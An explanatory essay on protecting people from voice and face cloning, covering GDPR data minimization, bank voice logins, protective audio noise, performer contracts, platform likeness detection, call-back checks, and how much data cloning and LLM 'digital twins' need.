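Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles for handling personal data. Purpose limitation requires an organization to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars the incompatible reuse described earlier. Data minimization requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Storage limitation forbids keeping data about identifiable people for longer than the purposes require. The organization must be able to show that it complies.

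Mara has these duties herself because she runs a clinic. She may ask a new patient about an old knee injury, but she has no reason to ask about religion. She can't give the phone numbers she collected for appointment reminders to a friend who sells running shoes. Minimization means holding the data her purpose requires, not as little as possible. A clinic with no treatment notes would also break the rule because its data would be inadequate.

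### How the duty became advice to post less

Consumer guidance applies similar reasoning to individuals, on the view that criminals cannot copy what nobody has posted. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) advises, "If possible, limit online content of your image or voice". It also recommends making accounts private and accepting only followers the user knows. The ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), a leaflet that the American bankers' charity produced with the FBI, says simply, "Limit your digital footprint", because "photos, voice clips and videos can be used to train deepfake models". Stay Safe Online, the website of the nonprofit National Cybersecurity Alliance, advises particular care with high-quality photos and videos, because posting less will "minimize the resources potential deepfake creators have".

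In July 2026 the FBI issued an alert about scammers who impersonate its staff. The alert's tips are all about checking who is making contact, not about posting less, but it refers readers to the 2024 alert, so the older advice still stands.

This advice leaves out the part about purpose. Mara publishes clips so that strangers can see and hear her before they book, and most of her clips would be necessary under Article 5. The leaflet's word "train" is also misleading. It suggests that posting a little less gives a model a little less to learn from, but an impersonator needs only a reference sample of about ten seconds.

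### Deleting 40 minutes of speech

An impersonator needs only one ten-second sample, and Mara's forty minutes of speech contain 240. If she removed half, 120 would remain. To leave less than one full sample, she would have to remove more than 2,390 of the 2,400 seconds, or over 99.5% of her speech.

She would also have to get rid of reposts and archived copies. Suppose she deletes all ten clips and, for each one, has a 90% chance that no copy survives where an impersonator could find it. If these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are gone is

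0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Mara would have given up her advertising and would still face a 65% chance that at least one clip survived. Her clips average four minutes, so any that survived would probably be long enough to copy her voice. The odds depend heavily on how many clips a person starts with.

| Clips online | Chance that all are gone, at 90% per clip | Chance that all are gone, at 99% per clip |
|---|---|---|
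| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

In practice, the clips' chances of surviving are not independent. A site that copied one of Mara's clips may have copied them all, and those copies will probably last or disappear together. If that were true of all ten, the chance that none survived would be 90%, so the chance for Mara is probably between 35% and 90%. Even if none survived, anyone could phone the clinic and record her asking how she can help.

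Minimization works better for organizations because the harm from a stolen customer database is roughly proportional to the number of people in it. An impersonator picks the best available sample of Mara's voice and gains little from the rest, so deleting the first 39 minutes of audio hardly changes her risk. The risk drops sharply only when the last usable sample is gone.

### Where posting less still helps

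People with almost no public recordings have to remove very little to fall below the few seconds an impersonator needs. Someone whose voice appears in a single wedding video can ask the couple to make it private, which will probably leave nothing for a stranger to use. A voicemail greeting may be the only other public sample, and the phone's standard greeting can replace it.

Many children are in the same position, because relatives have most of the few recordings of them. A child's voice also changes, so a recording made at seven will be a poor sample of the adult's voice, though it would still be good enough for a fake call to a grandparent that year. The FBI's advice about private accounts is most useful for photos, which call for more caution because one is enough to make a fake image.

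Inference is different because each detail narrows the search a little. In the earlier example, an average of 0.8 other physiotherapists fitted the four facts in Mara's forum posts by chance. If she had never mentioned the year she qualified, which she shares with one in 30 physiotherapists, about 24 others would have fitted. If she had left out the county too, about 1,200 would have. Mara can also take the year off her professional profile, where few patients will miss it, so that it no longer links the profile to her posts. Old copies may survive, but she doesn't need to erase every detail to make a match less certain.

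Less material can also mean a worse copy, especially for people with strong accents or unusual voices, but the difference may be small. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists one free system that needs only half a minute to two minutes of speech for retraining. Mara would have to delete 38 of her 40 minutes of speech to get down to two minutes.

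### Duties for those who hold the data

Article 5 of the GDPR binds the companies that store what people publish, and these companies can act for millions of people at once. In November 2022 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million because Facebook's tools for finding friends had let strangers collect phone numbers and other details of up to 533 million users. Platforms can limit how many pages a visitor may open, require a login, or block accounts that behave like scraping programs. These measures make it harder to build a face search engine or to check every member of a forum against a list of names. They do little against someone who wants to clone one voice, because that person needs to open only one clip, as an ordinary visitor would.

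Retention matters more for recordings that were never public. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's recordings from its Alexa voice assistant indefinitely and had undermined parents' requests to delete them. Call centers and cloning services also hold clean recordings of identifiable speakers. Deleting the audio isn't enough if a cloning service keeps the speaker embedding, since many systems can produce the voice from that alone. Purpose limitation would also forbid obtaining recordings for research and then selling the voice, which the voice actors suing Lovo say happened to them.

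### Voice login at banks

Banks can reduce the harm from a copied voice by no longer accepting voice logins, even if no one deletes a clip. Some let customers log in by speaking a phrase, which software compares with a stored voiceprint. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, reports that banks have relied on such checks for more than a decade. Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that accepting a voiceprint to move a lot of money was "a crazy thing to still be doing".

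Hong and colleagues tested whether cloned voices could pass a speaker verification program. They trained three free cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the program to accept a stranger's natural voice only once in 10,000 attempts, but it accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones from the three systems.

The researchers trained the verification program themselves, so a bank's product might perform better or worse. Adding software that detects artificial speech helped only against the kinds of clones it was trained on. Its equal error rate was 0.83% for those clones and 24.84% when the test included eight systems that were not in its training data.

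Real bank checks have failed too. In the BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a reporter phoned Santander and used an AI copy of her own voice to say "my voice is my password". This was one customer testing her own account, and a thief might have faced other obstacles. ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes voice attacks on banks as rising rapidly but not yet universal.

Some banks still verify customers by voice. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a British ruling on a customer's complaint, describes voice recognition as one way Halifax can verify customers. Amazon announced that it would close its voice login service for call centers on May 20, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025). The closure is weak evidence of a wider move away from voice login, because a consultant quoted in the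 article blamed Amazon's lack of effort.

European regulators could use Article 5 of the GDPR to argue against voice login. If a voiceprint check accepts about half of cloned voices, a bank will find it hard to show that the voiceprint is adequate for its purpose, or that the bank needs to store one. Dropping the check would remove one use for a cloned voice and one database of biometric data.

### Adding noise before posting

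Mara could also keep her clips online and try to make them useless for cloning. Protective noise is a small change to a recording or image that people barely notice but that misleads a model. For a voice, the calculation looks for noise δ that makes this distance small:

distance between *E*(*x* + δ) and *e′*

Here *x* is the recording, *E* is the speaker encoder, and *e′* is the embedding of a different person. The model then receives a clip that sounds like Mara to her patients but has an embedding close to someone else's. The noise must also be too quiet for listeners to notice.

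*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) uses a model of hearing to enforce that limit. A loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in pitch, so the method works out how much noise each moment of speech can hide and trims any excess after every step of the calculation. Earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands of steps to balance protection against sound quality, and Xu reports that this one is up to 45 times faster. The tests used 500 recordings and four free cloning systems. But Xu designed the noise using the encoders of those same four systems, and Mara can't know which system an impersonator will use.

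In RVCBench, Jin and colleagues tested several published kinds of protective noise on a wider range of models. The best two, SafeSpeech and a variant of it, made the copies less like the speaker for most models. When the researchers ran protected recordings through an ordinary noise-removal program before cloning them, the copies improved slightly for some models but remained noticeably worse than copies of unprotected recordings.

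Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *De-AntiFake*, warning that protective noise may give people "a false sense of security". They tested three kinds of noise against six cloning methods. Existing cleaning methods neutralized a considerable part of the noise, though they also damaged the voice. The team's own cleaning method restored the voice better, and it remained hard to defeat even when the person adding the noise knew exactly how it worked.

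The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues used a general program for removing background sounds, while Fan and colleagues deliberately worked to recover the voice. Protective noise will therefore probably stop a casual impersonator who gives up when the first copy sounds wrong, but not a determined one.

Audible noise may last longer. *SceneGuard* (2025) adds background sound that suits the scene, and reports that the protection survived compression and simple filtering. The added sound makes the speech less pleasant to hear. Protected speech scored 2.03 on a standard measure of sound quality, below the 3 that the researchers regard as the ideal minimum. The method also targets models that train on a person's recordings, so it may do less against zero-shot cloning.

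Methods for protecting photos are in a similar contest with methods for removing the protection. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that its noise withstood blurring, compression and resizing, but the test scored image quality and didn't measure whether the resulting face still resembled the person. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) measured the likeness of faces after stronger cleaning. Pictures made from the cleaned photos scored 0.61 with an older protection, PhotoGuard, and 0.55 with the new one, a modest improvement on a scale where lower scores mean better protection.

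*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) explains that people who protect an image with noise must fit the noise to a particular model before publishing, while someone misusing the image can clean it and choose a different model later. The noise Mara adds to a file today won't adapt to next year's systems. It also can't protect the 40 minutes she has already published, and one clean sample is enough to impersonate her.

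### Who should have to act?

Telling people to post less puts the work on those who have done nothing wrong. The women whose photos Grok altered had posted ordinary pictures, and X could have refused the requests for all of them at once. Posting less also hurts some people more than others. An office worker can delete a few videos and lose little, but Mara would lose patients. The advice can also turn into blame, and a victim who thinks she should have posted less may be slower to report the crime.

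Defenders of the advice to share less reply that nobody else acts in time. Stay Safe Online, which gives this advice, also says that the law takes time to catch up with the technology. The US bill on digital replicas, for example, is stuck in the Senate, so a parent deciding today whether to post a birthday video can't rely on it.

The reply is convincing only where people can post less without giving up much, and where doing so protects them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. By that test, a parent can reasonably keep a child's videos private. But Mara could delete her whole channel and still not be protected, while a bank can protect all its customers by dropping voice login.

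Slow laws also don't justify choosing data minimization over other precautions. In the same 2024 alert, the FBI advises families to agree on a secret word, and tells people who get a suspicious call to hang up and phone the organization on a number they have looked up themselves. These steps still leave the work to potential victims, but they take little effort. A patient who gets a strange call that seems to come from Mara can hang up and phone the clinic, which works equally well whether she has 40 minutes of her voice online or none.

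## How do people protect themselves when their work requires publicity?

Recordings and photos that promote a person's work usually make good reference samples for impersonators too. A voice actor's demo reel has to be clean and varied, so that a casting director can hear the actor cheerful, tired and stern within a few minutes. Some cloning systems copy the emotion of a sample along with the voice, so an impersonator can pick the mood that suits the fraud. A headshot shows the whole face, close up and evenly lit. A podcast interview adds long stretches of unscripted talk, often with stories about family and colleagues that a fraudster could mention.

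People whose work requires publicity would lose clients if they published less material or lowered its quality. They therefore mostly leave it online and try to control other things, such as the terms on which an employer may digitally copy a performer or how a company approves payments.

### Voice actors and the 60-second rule

For *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 American voice actors with 4 to 20 years of experience, for about an hour each. The actors considered auditions one of the riskiest parts of their work, because they send a recording before they have a contract, sometimes to an anonymous client. Five of the 20 had heard their audition recordings in released work they had not been hired for.

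Some actors mentioned putting beeps into their samples to make them unusable. Most rejected the idea because a spoiled sample might lose them the job.

Many actors instead limit the length of what they send. In *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, the study of synthetic voice risks described earlier, voice actors said they refuse any audition longer than 60 seconds unless the job is an audiobook. They regard a longer request with vague details as an attempt to harvest speech. One actor interviewed by Sharma and colleagues said the reverse, that commercials may need longer samples but audiobooks should not need more than 60 seconds. The limit is evidently a matter of custom, and the warning sign is a request that seems too long for the job.

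The rule does not prevent cloning, because 60 seconds of speech contain six ten-second samples. It makes more sense as a defense against people who collect training data. A company that wanted 10,000 hours of speech, the low end of what developers gather, would need 600,000 one-minute auditions but only 120,000 five-minute ones. The protection is still modest, since a collector can also copy the actors' public reels.

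### What voice actors put in contracts

Once an actor has the job, the contract determines what the client may do with the recordings. One interviewee had recorded the original male voice of a large company's voice assistant without asking a lawyer to read the contract. The contract allowed use "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". He later learned from his daughter and a friend that the company had rented his voice to other firms, and it was used in commercials, explainer videos and a video game without further pay to him. He renegotiated for more money, but the original deal kept his rate low.

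The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US professional group, advises actors to settle such questions in advance. According to NAVA's *Synthetic/AI Voices*, a contract should state the medium of use, the start and end dates, how the client will store the voice and who can access it. It should also limit machine training and let the actor opt out. NAVA (2025) offers a free contract addendum with AI terms that non-union actors can attach themselves. It advises union members who find words such as "simulation" or "digital double" in a contract to take the job and report the clause, so that the union can fight it without putting them at risk.

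NAVA also tells actors everywhere to learn about a California law and a New York law. Both make a contract clause unenforceable if it lets an employer use a replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person, it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it.

Contract terms work only if the people handling the recordings know about them. One actor in the PRAC3 interviews had a "No-AI" clause for a video game, but the developers never saw it and synthesized the voice anyway. Another found that a publisher had agreed to voice replication in a contract exhibit the actor had not seen. The actors also had no way to track files after delivery, so they usually discovered misuse by chance.

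### Screen performers and their unions

Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, have the most detailed terms. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that under the film and television contract, the employer owns the replica it makes of a performer but needs consent to use it and usually has to pay the performer again. The same rules apply to voices. But a producer may refuse to hire somebody who withholds consent, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024).

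The current version of that contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Screen Daily (2026) reports that 91.4% of voting members approved it. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the changes, several of which respond to the fact that copying has become easier:

- The protections now explicitly cover a replica that a producer builds from ordinary footage of the film, without scanning the performer.
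- A producer who uses a replica that the performer already owns must pay at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them.
- For films and shows that start shooting from July 2027, a producer needs consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.
- Producers may use recordings of auditions only for casting, and must limit access to replicas to people with a business need.

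The most important change for performers is that a producer with enough footage can now copy them without a scan, so they can no longer prevent copying by refusing one. Their union has responded by regulating the use of copies, whether or not they come from a scan.

The contract is weaker on training. A producer that sells performances to an outside company to train a public AI system must notify the union and discuss the deal if asked, but the summary mentions no right for the performers to refuse. The limits on biometric data cover fingerprints, palmprints and iris scans but not measurements of the face or voice.

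Commercials have separate terms, under which advertisers must normally give 48 hours' notice before a job that involves making or using a replica, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* describes a standard consent form that also covers replicas made from existing material.

Producers can use a wholly artificial performer instead of copying a real person, which leaves no performer to ask for consent or to pay. The 2026 contract allows this only if the artificial performer adds "significant additional value" compared with both a human and a human's replica. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the two sides did not define that phrase, so arbitrators may have to define it.

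Members of the British actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in December 2025 to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026), but the ballot was only indicative. Refusing would also protect actors less than it once did because replicas can now be made without a scan, which is why SAG-AFTRA extended its protections to cover such replicas.

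All these terms bind producers and advertisers. A stranger who clones an actor's voice from a trailer has signed nothing.

### Searching for fakes on YouTube

Creators who publish their own videos have no employer to bargain with, but they can look for AI copies of themselves. YouTube's likeness detection compares new uploads with the faces of people who have enrolled and shows them videos in which their face may be altered or artificial. YouTube opened the tool to creators in its partner program in October 2025 and to all adult creators in May 2026, though not in every country (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*).

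To enroll, a person gives YouTube a government identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube uses the video and images from the person's uploads to compute a template of their face. It keeps the selfie video, the template and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last signed in, or until they turn the feature off. Details from the identity document stay in a separate payments profile, which the person can delete.

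A creator who hands over a face-recognition template gives up more sensitive data than the headshots they had published, because the GDPR protects the template more strictly.

Google, which owns YouTube, has also faced a dispute over what it may do with the biometric data. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI* (2025) cites experts who said that the privacy policy technically allowed the company to train AI on this data. YouTube states on its help page that it does not train Google's generative models on the data without consent, and that users can choose whether their templates are used to improve detection. Both may be right, since the experts were describing what the policy permits and YouTube was describing its practice. But a help page is a weaker guarantee than a negotiated contract.

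In return, YouTube scans each new upload once for the creator. It does not scan older uploads, so the tool can't find a fake posted before the creator enrolled. Removal is not automatic, and YouTube considers whether a video is parody or satire. Rijo reports that since August 2026 creators have also been able to make a claim that blocks a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on grounds such as consent or public interest, but not on the grounds that the video was labeled as AI-generated. YouTube warns that the tool may miss altered videos but does not say how often.

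The tool has been slower to cover voices. On December 4, 2026, YouTube began letting artists search for AI imitations of their singing (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). Detection of speaking voices was due later in 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). Until it arrives, the tool won't detect a clone of someone's speech played over stock footage.

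The search also covers only YouTube. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* that TikTok was testing a similar tool in July. If every platform builds its own, people who want full coverage may have to register their faces with each one.

### Selling an authorized copy

Some people license replicas of themselves, which appeal to buyers because they save money. According to Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026), brands can cut the cost of website images by 90% or more by using AI-generated models instead of photographing human ones.

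The footballers Cristian Volpato and Jorginho have signed over rights to their faces and voices to an American startup, according to Zazoom's *La svolta dell' IA nel calcio* (2026). *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026) identifies the company as Callandor and reports that Volpato's deal also covers his movement patterns and performance data. Brands check a registry of the permissions he has set and can then run a campaign without negotiating each use, which means he gives up some control over individual deals.

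Licensing can bring in money and settle what legitimate companies may do, but it doesn't stop impersonators and could even help them. Published photos seldom show enough about how a person moves, but a detailed capture does, so leaking one would be worse than leaking a few photos. Fans who are used to authorized copies may also be less suspicious of an unauthorized one.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, describes the safeguards in union terms for licensing voice replicas for audio advertisements. The performer can opt out, is paid for each new commercial, and can expect the producer to delete all copies of the voice when the employment ends.

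### Checking the request instead of the voice

Executives can rarely stay out of public view, and their companies have more to lose from a single fake call. In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a video conference with fakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The fraud worked because seeing and hearing people who appeared to be the right colleagues was enough for the employee to release the money.

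A call-back rule, the workplace version of the FBI's advice to hang up and phone back, removes that weakness. The employee dials the number in the company's own records. Callers can fake the number on the screen, and a number they supply is even less reliable. The method fails if the impersonator has also taken over the colleague's phone, so companies often require a second person to approve large payments.

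An agreed phrase, or a question only the real person could answer, can verify a caller's identity during the call. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call from somebody who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This check works only if neither person has mentioned the phrase or answer in public, and if the person receiving the call asks for it without offering it.

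Phrases work only in small groups. Suppose a clinic gave one phrase to 300 patients, and each had a 1% chance of letting it slip to the wrong person. The chance that it stayed secret would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A call-back needs no secret, so it suits a large group better. Neither method requires anyone to hand over biometric data or remove a video, but they don't help against a fake advertisement, because the people who see it never speak to the person it imitates.

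### Do people publish less, and do these measures work?

The evidence that people withdraw from public view consists mostly of individual cases, such as the voice actors who deleted their social media accounts after harassers cloned their voices. V.O.I.C.E lists self-censorship after voice abuse as a risk but does not measure how common it is. The PRAC3 interviews can't show this either, because Sharma and colleagues spoke only to people who still earned their living from their voices. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two researchers and possibly some participants.

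There is little direct evidence that the protective measures work, and much of the advice comes from organizations that benefit when people take it. Callandor earns money from licensing, and law firms advise the advertisers who need consent forms. Unions and NAVA don't sell replicas, but they represent one side in a negotiation. These sources are useful for learning what a contract or product contains, but not for judging whether its users suffer fewer fakes. The PRAC3 interviews are better evidence on contracts because the actors described failures as well as precautions. The case for call-backs rests mainly on how they work, though the Ferrari call is an encouraging example of a related check.

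### What Mara could reasonably do

Mara should leave her clips online and rely on other precautions. The easiest is to state on her booking page and in her appointment emails that the clinic never asks for money or bank details in an unexpected call, and that patients who get one should hang up and ring the number on the booking page. She could also agree on a code phrase with her family and a call-back rule with her accountant. If her bank accepts her voice as a password, she should ask the bank to turn that feature off.

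If a company invites her to record an exercise course, NAVA's questions about use, duration, storage and training apply to her as much as to an actor. Keeping her original video files would also help her show that a fake reuses her footage.

Enrolling with YouTube is a closer decision. If her clips are there, the tool might catch a fake of her recommending a supplement. It is free but requires her identity document and a template of her face. Stout reports that YouTube also denies advertising income to AI personas posing as human health experts, but a supplement seller makes money from selling the supplement, not from ads. A physiotherapist who hasn't been imitated yet could reasonably wait, though the tool won't find fakes uploaded before she enrolls.

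Her publicity also helps patients check a suspicious video, because they can compare it with her own channel and call a clinic whose number is easy to find.

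## How little data will future models need?

Few people have published a forecast of how much material future models will need to imitate somebody. The clearest one, from 2020, overshot. Past sample sizes are not much help either. A more useful question is which of a person's traits a short sample can show, because a model has to guess the rest from similar people.

### The forecasts that exist

Hwang (2020) argued in *Deepfakes*, a May report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, that machine learning "remains extremely dependent on data". He noted that researchers liked to fake celebrities and politicians because so much footage of them existed. He expected fakes made from less data to be worse, so the cost of gathering data would limit whom anyone could fake persuasively. In a July 2020 paper for a research center at Georgetown University, he again listed the availability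 of data among the constraints on skilled attackers.

Hwang's view was common at the time. Tandogan and Sencar (2020), in *Estimating Uniqueness of I-Vector Based Representation of Human Voice*, put the speech needed to fake a voice at between a couple of minutes and several hours. Less than three years later, VALL-E copied voices from three seconds of speech. Hwang was right that models depend on data, but most of that data turned out to come from people other than the one being imitated. He also wrote that a trained model is a small piece of software that is easy to pass on, which helps explain the change.

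Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, made a newer forecast in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026). He expects systems that imitate how a person moves, sounds and speaks across situations, and scammers who use avatars that respond during live calls. He expects this because video models can now separate a person's identity from their movements, which lets developers work on keeping behavior consistent over time. Lyu says a few seconds of audio are already enough to clone a voice, and he predicts better quality rather than smaller samples.

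The past trend is a poor guide to how much data future models will need. Unit selection needed perhaps 30 hours of speech in 2010 and VALL-E needed three seconds in 2023, so the requirement halved about 15 times in 13 years. At that pace, a clone would now need about an eighth of a second, less than one syllable, but sample lengths have hardly changed since 2023. The earlier drop came mostly from a change of method, and there is no sign that another such change is due.

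### What three seconds of speech can hold

Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 yes-or-no answers, or 33 bits, because

log₂ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 32.9

Compression programs can store recognizable speech at 6 kilobits per second, so three seconds take up 18,000 bits. That is more than 500 times the 33 bits needed to single out one person among everyone alive. But most of the 18,000 bits describe the words, the room and the microphone, and researchers disagree about how many describe the speaker.

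| What the figure measures | Bits |
|---|---|
| Singling out one of 8 billion people | 33 |
| Speaker identity in a voice, range of earlier estimates | 14 to 120 |
| Speaker identity in 5 seconds, Tandogan and Sencar | 43 to 70 |
| The same, when the speech varies more freely | About 13 to 40 |
| Everything in 3 seconds at 6 kilobits per second | 18,000 |

Tandogan and Sencar analyzed more than 1.5 million clips of TEDx speakers and the dialogue of 1,595 film actors. They found that doubling a clip's length added about 20 bits of identifying information. At that rate, ten seconds would hold about 33 bits even in the worst case in the table, just enough to single out one person in the world's population. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different conditions. The study also used an old method of representing voices, which newer programs may beat.

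Singh and Raj (2025), in *Human Voice is Unique*, reached a similar range by another method. They listed 44 measurable features of a voice, such as pitch and breathiness, and assumed that each has only a few distinguishable levels. With two levels per feature, there are 2⁴⁴ possible voices, and the chance that a given person's voice matches anyone else's among 10 billion people is about 1 in 1,800. With three levels, it is about 1 in 100 billion. The calculation treats the features as independent, which is doubtful because Singh and Raj describe one of them as derived from another.

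It also gives each person a fixed set of levels, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues dispute in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). They review eight decades of research and conclude that no evidence supports a stable, unique voiceprint. A person's voice changes with mood, health, age, listener and recording conditions. One of their examples is Lawrence Kersta, who reported in 1962 that he identified speakers correctly 99.65% of the time. However, he used isolated words recorded in the same period, and the right speaker was always among the candidates. Tandogan and Sencar's loss of 30 bits is consistent with this, because they allowed for how much each speaker varies.

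### What sets the floor

Identifying Mara is different from describing her voice. A phone number identifies one line among billions without describing the person who answers. Similarly, 33 bits would be enough to find Mara in a catalog of every voice on earth, but no such catalog exists, so a cloning system has to work out how she sounds from the clip itself.

The limit is therefore which of her traits the clip happens to show, because the system has to guess the rest, such as how she sounds when frightened, from similar voices. If ρ is the correlation between a trait in the clip and a trait outside it, then a prediction that simply scales one trait to the other leaves this share of the differences between people unexplained:

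1 − ρ²

In an invented example where a trait in the clip has a correlation (ρ) of 0.8 with a trait the clip doesn't reveal, 36% of the variance in the second trait stays unexplained. The typical error in predicting it is 60% of what it would be with no clip. Training on more people gives a better estimate of ρ but doesn't change it. A better model may find other traits in the clip that help, so today's systems can still improve on short samples, but they can't eliminate error on anything the clip doesn't determine.

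Clones of people with voice disorders were easier to spot, as described earlier, but the evidence on other groups is mixed. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) compares copies of queer and transgender voices with copies of other voices, using six cloning systems and three programs that score likeness. By all three scores, LinaSpeech copied the queer and transgender voices less closely than the others, while E2TTS copied them more closely. For ZONOS, one score was better for those voices, one was worse and one showed no difference. The scoring programs may explain the mixed results, since they give conflicting scores for the same recordings.

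### Guessing a voice from a face

A model wouldn't need a voice sample if it could infer a person's voice from their face. The two are related, because sex, age and weight affect both. In *Vclip*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a program on online videos to score how well a face and a voice fit together. Given a true pair and a false pair, it scored the true pair higher about 90% of the time. Detecting sex could account for much of that result. If half the false pairs put a man's face with a woman's voice, a program that detected only sex would reach 75%.

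The researchers then generated 5,000 artificial voices and kept the ten that best fitted each face. They tested this on the faces of 500 people whose real voices they had.

| Voice | Likeness to the person's real voice | Fit with the face |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, chosen without looking at the face | 0.131 | 0.021 |
| Artificial, chosen to fit the face | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| Clone made from a recording | 0.588 | Not reported |
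| The person's real voice | Not applicable | 0.307 |

Giving the model a person's face closed about a quarter of the gap between a random voice and a proper clone. The researchers think that a face doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a voice, and that many voices suit one face equally well.

The last column matters more for fraud. By the program's measure, the chosen voices fitted the faces as well as the real ones did. A patient who has talked to Mara would notice the wrong voice, but a stranger who sees her headshot in a fake advertisement has nothing to compare the voice with. An impersonator therefore needs no recording of her to target strangers.

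Generating a face from a voice has the same limit. Speech2Face, a system MIT researchers presented in 2019, did this from a few seconds of speech. The faces matched the speaker's sex 94% of the time and were roughly the right age, but they looked too average for anyone to recognize a particular person. The system was also less reliable on ethnicity for groups with few speakers in its training videos.

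### Simulating a person's answers

AI could also imitate people's opinions and decisions. Researchers call a language model a "digital twin" when it uses information about a real person to answer questions as that person would. In the best-known attempt, from November 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford simulated 1,052 American adults from interviews of about two hours each. An AI interviewer asked participants about their lives and their views on social issues. The simulations then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and the researchers compared the answers with the participants' own.

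Park's team reported a headline figure of 85%, which is easy to misread as raw accuracy. Because people don't answer surveys consistently, the team divided each simulation's accuracy by how well participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and gender, already reached about 70% on the same scale.

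The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. The current version, Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), includes simpler baselines.

| Basis for the answer | Answers that match the participant's | Share of the participant's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
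| A short self-description | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the scale that produced the well-known 85% result. The interview still adds ten percentage points of raw accuracy, about half the gap between that baseline and how consistently participants repeated their own answers.

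An interview's length seems to matter less than the topics it covers. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Replacing the interview with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%, so the simulations relied much more on facts than on how the person talked. The interviews contained explicit answers to about 10% of the survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about another 40%.

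Mara's 40 minutes of speech have the same problem as the short clip. They contain about 6,000 words, nearly as many as the average interview, but they are about knees and shoulders, so they give a model little information about her religion or her trust in Congress. Her networking profile is closer to the short self-descriptions, which did no better than guessing the most common answer.

### Opinions are easier than decisions

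The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations missed by 0.28 on average with the interview and by 0.27 with demographic facts alone. Predicting the average choice for everyone also missed by 0.28. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players were also too rational, choosing the highest-earning option more often than people do.

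Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found even less benefit from personal data. They took people who had already answered more than 500 questions, gave all those answers to a language model, and ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as

1 − (distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

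If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. The measure is generous, since random answers scored 62.9%.

| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The second and third rows are too close in accuracy to tell apart. The correlation did improve, but 0.197 means the twins captured only about 4% of the differences between people.

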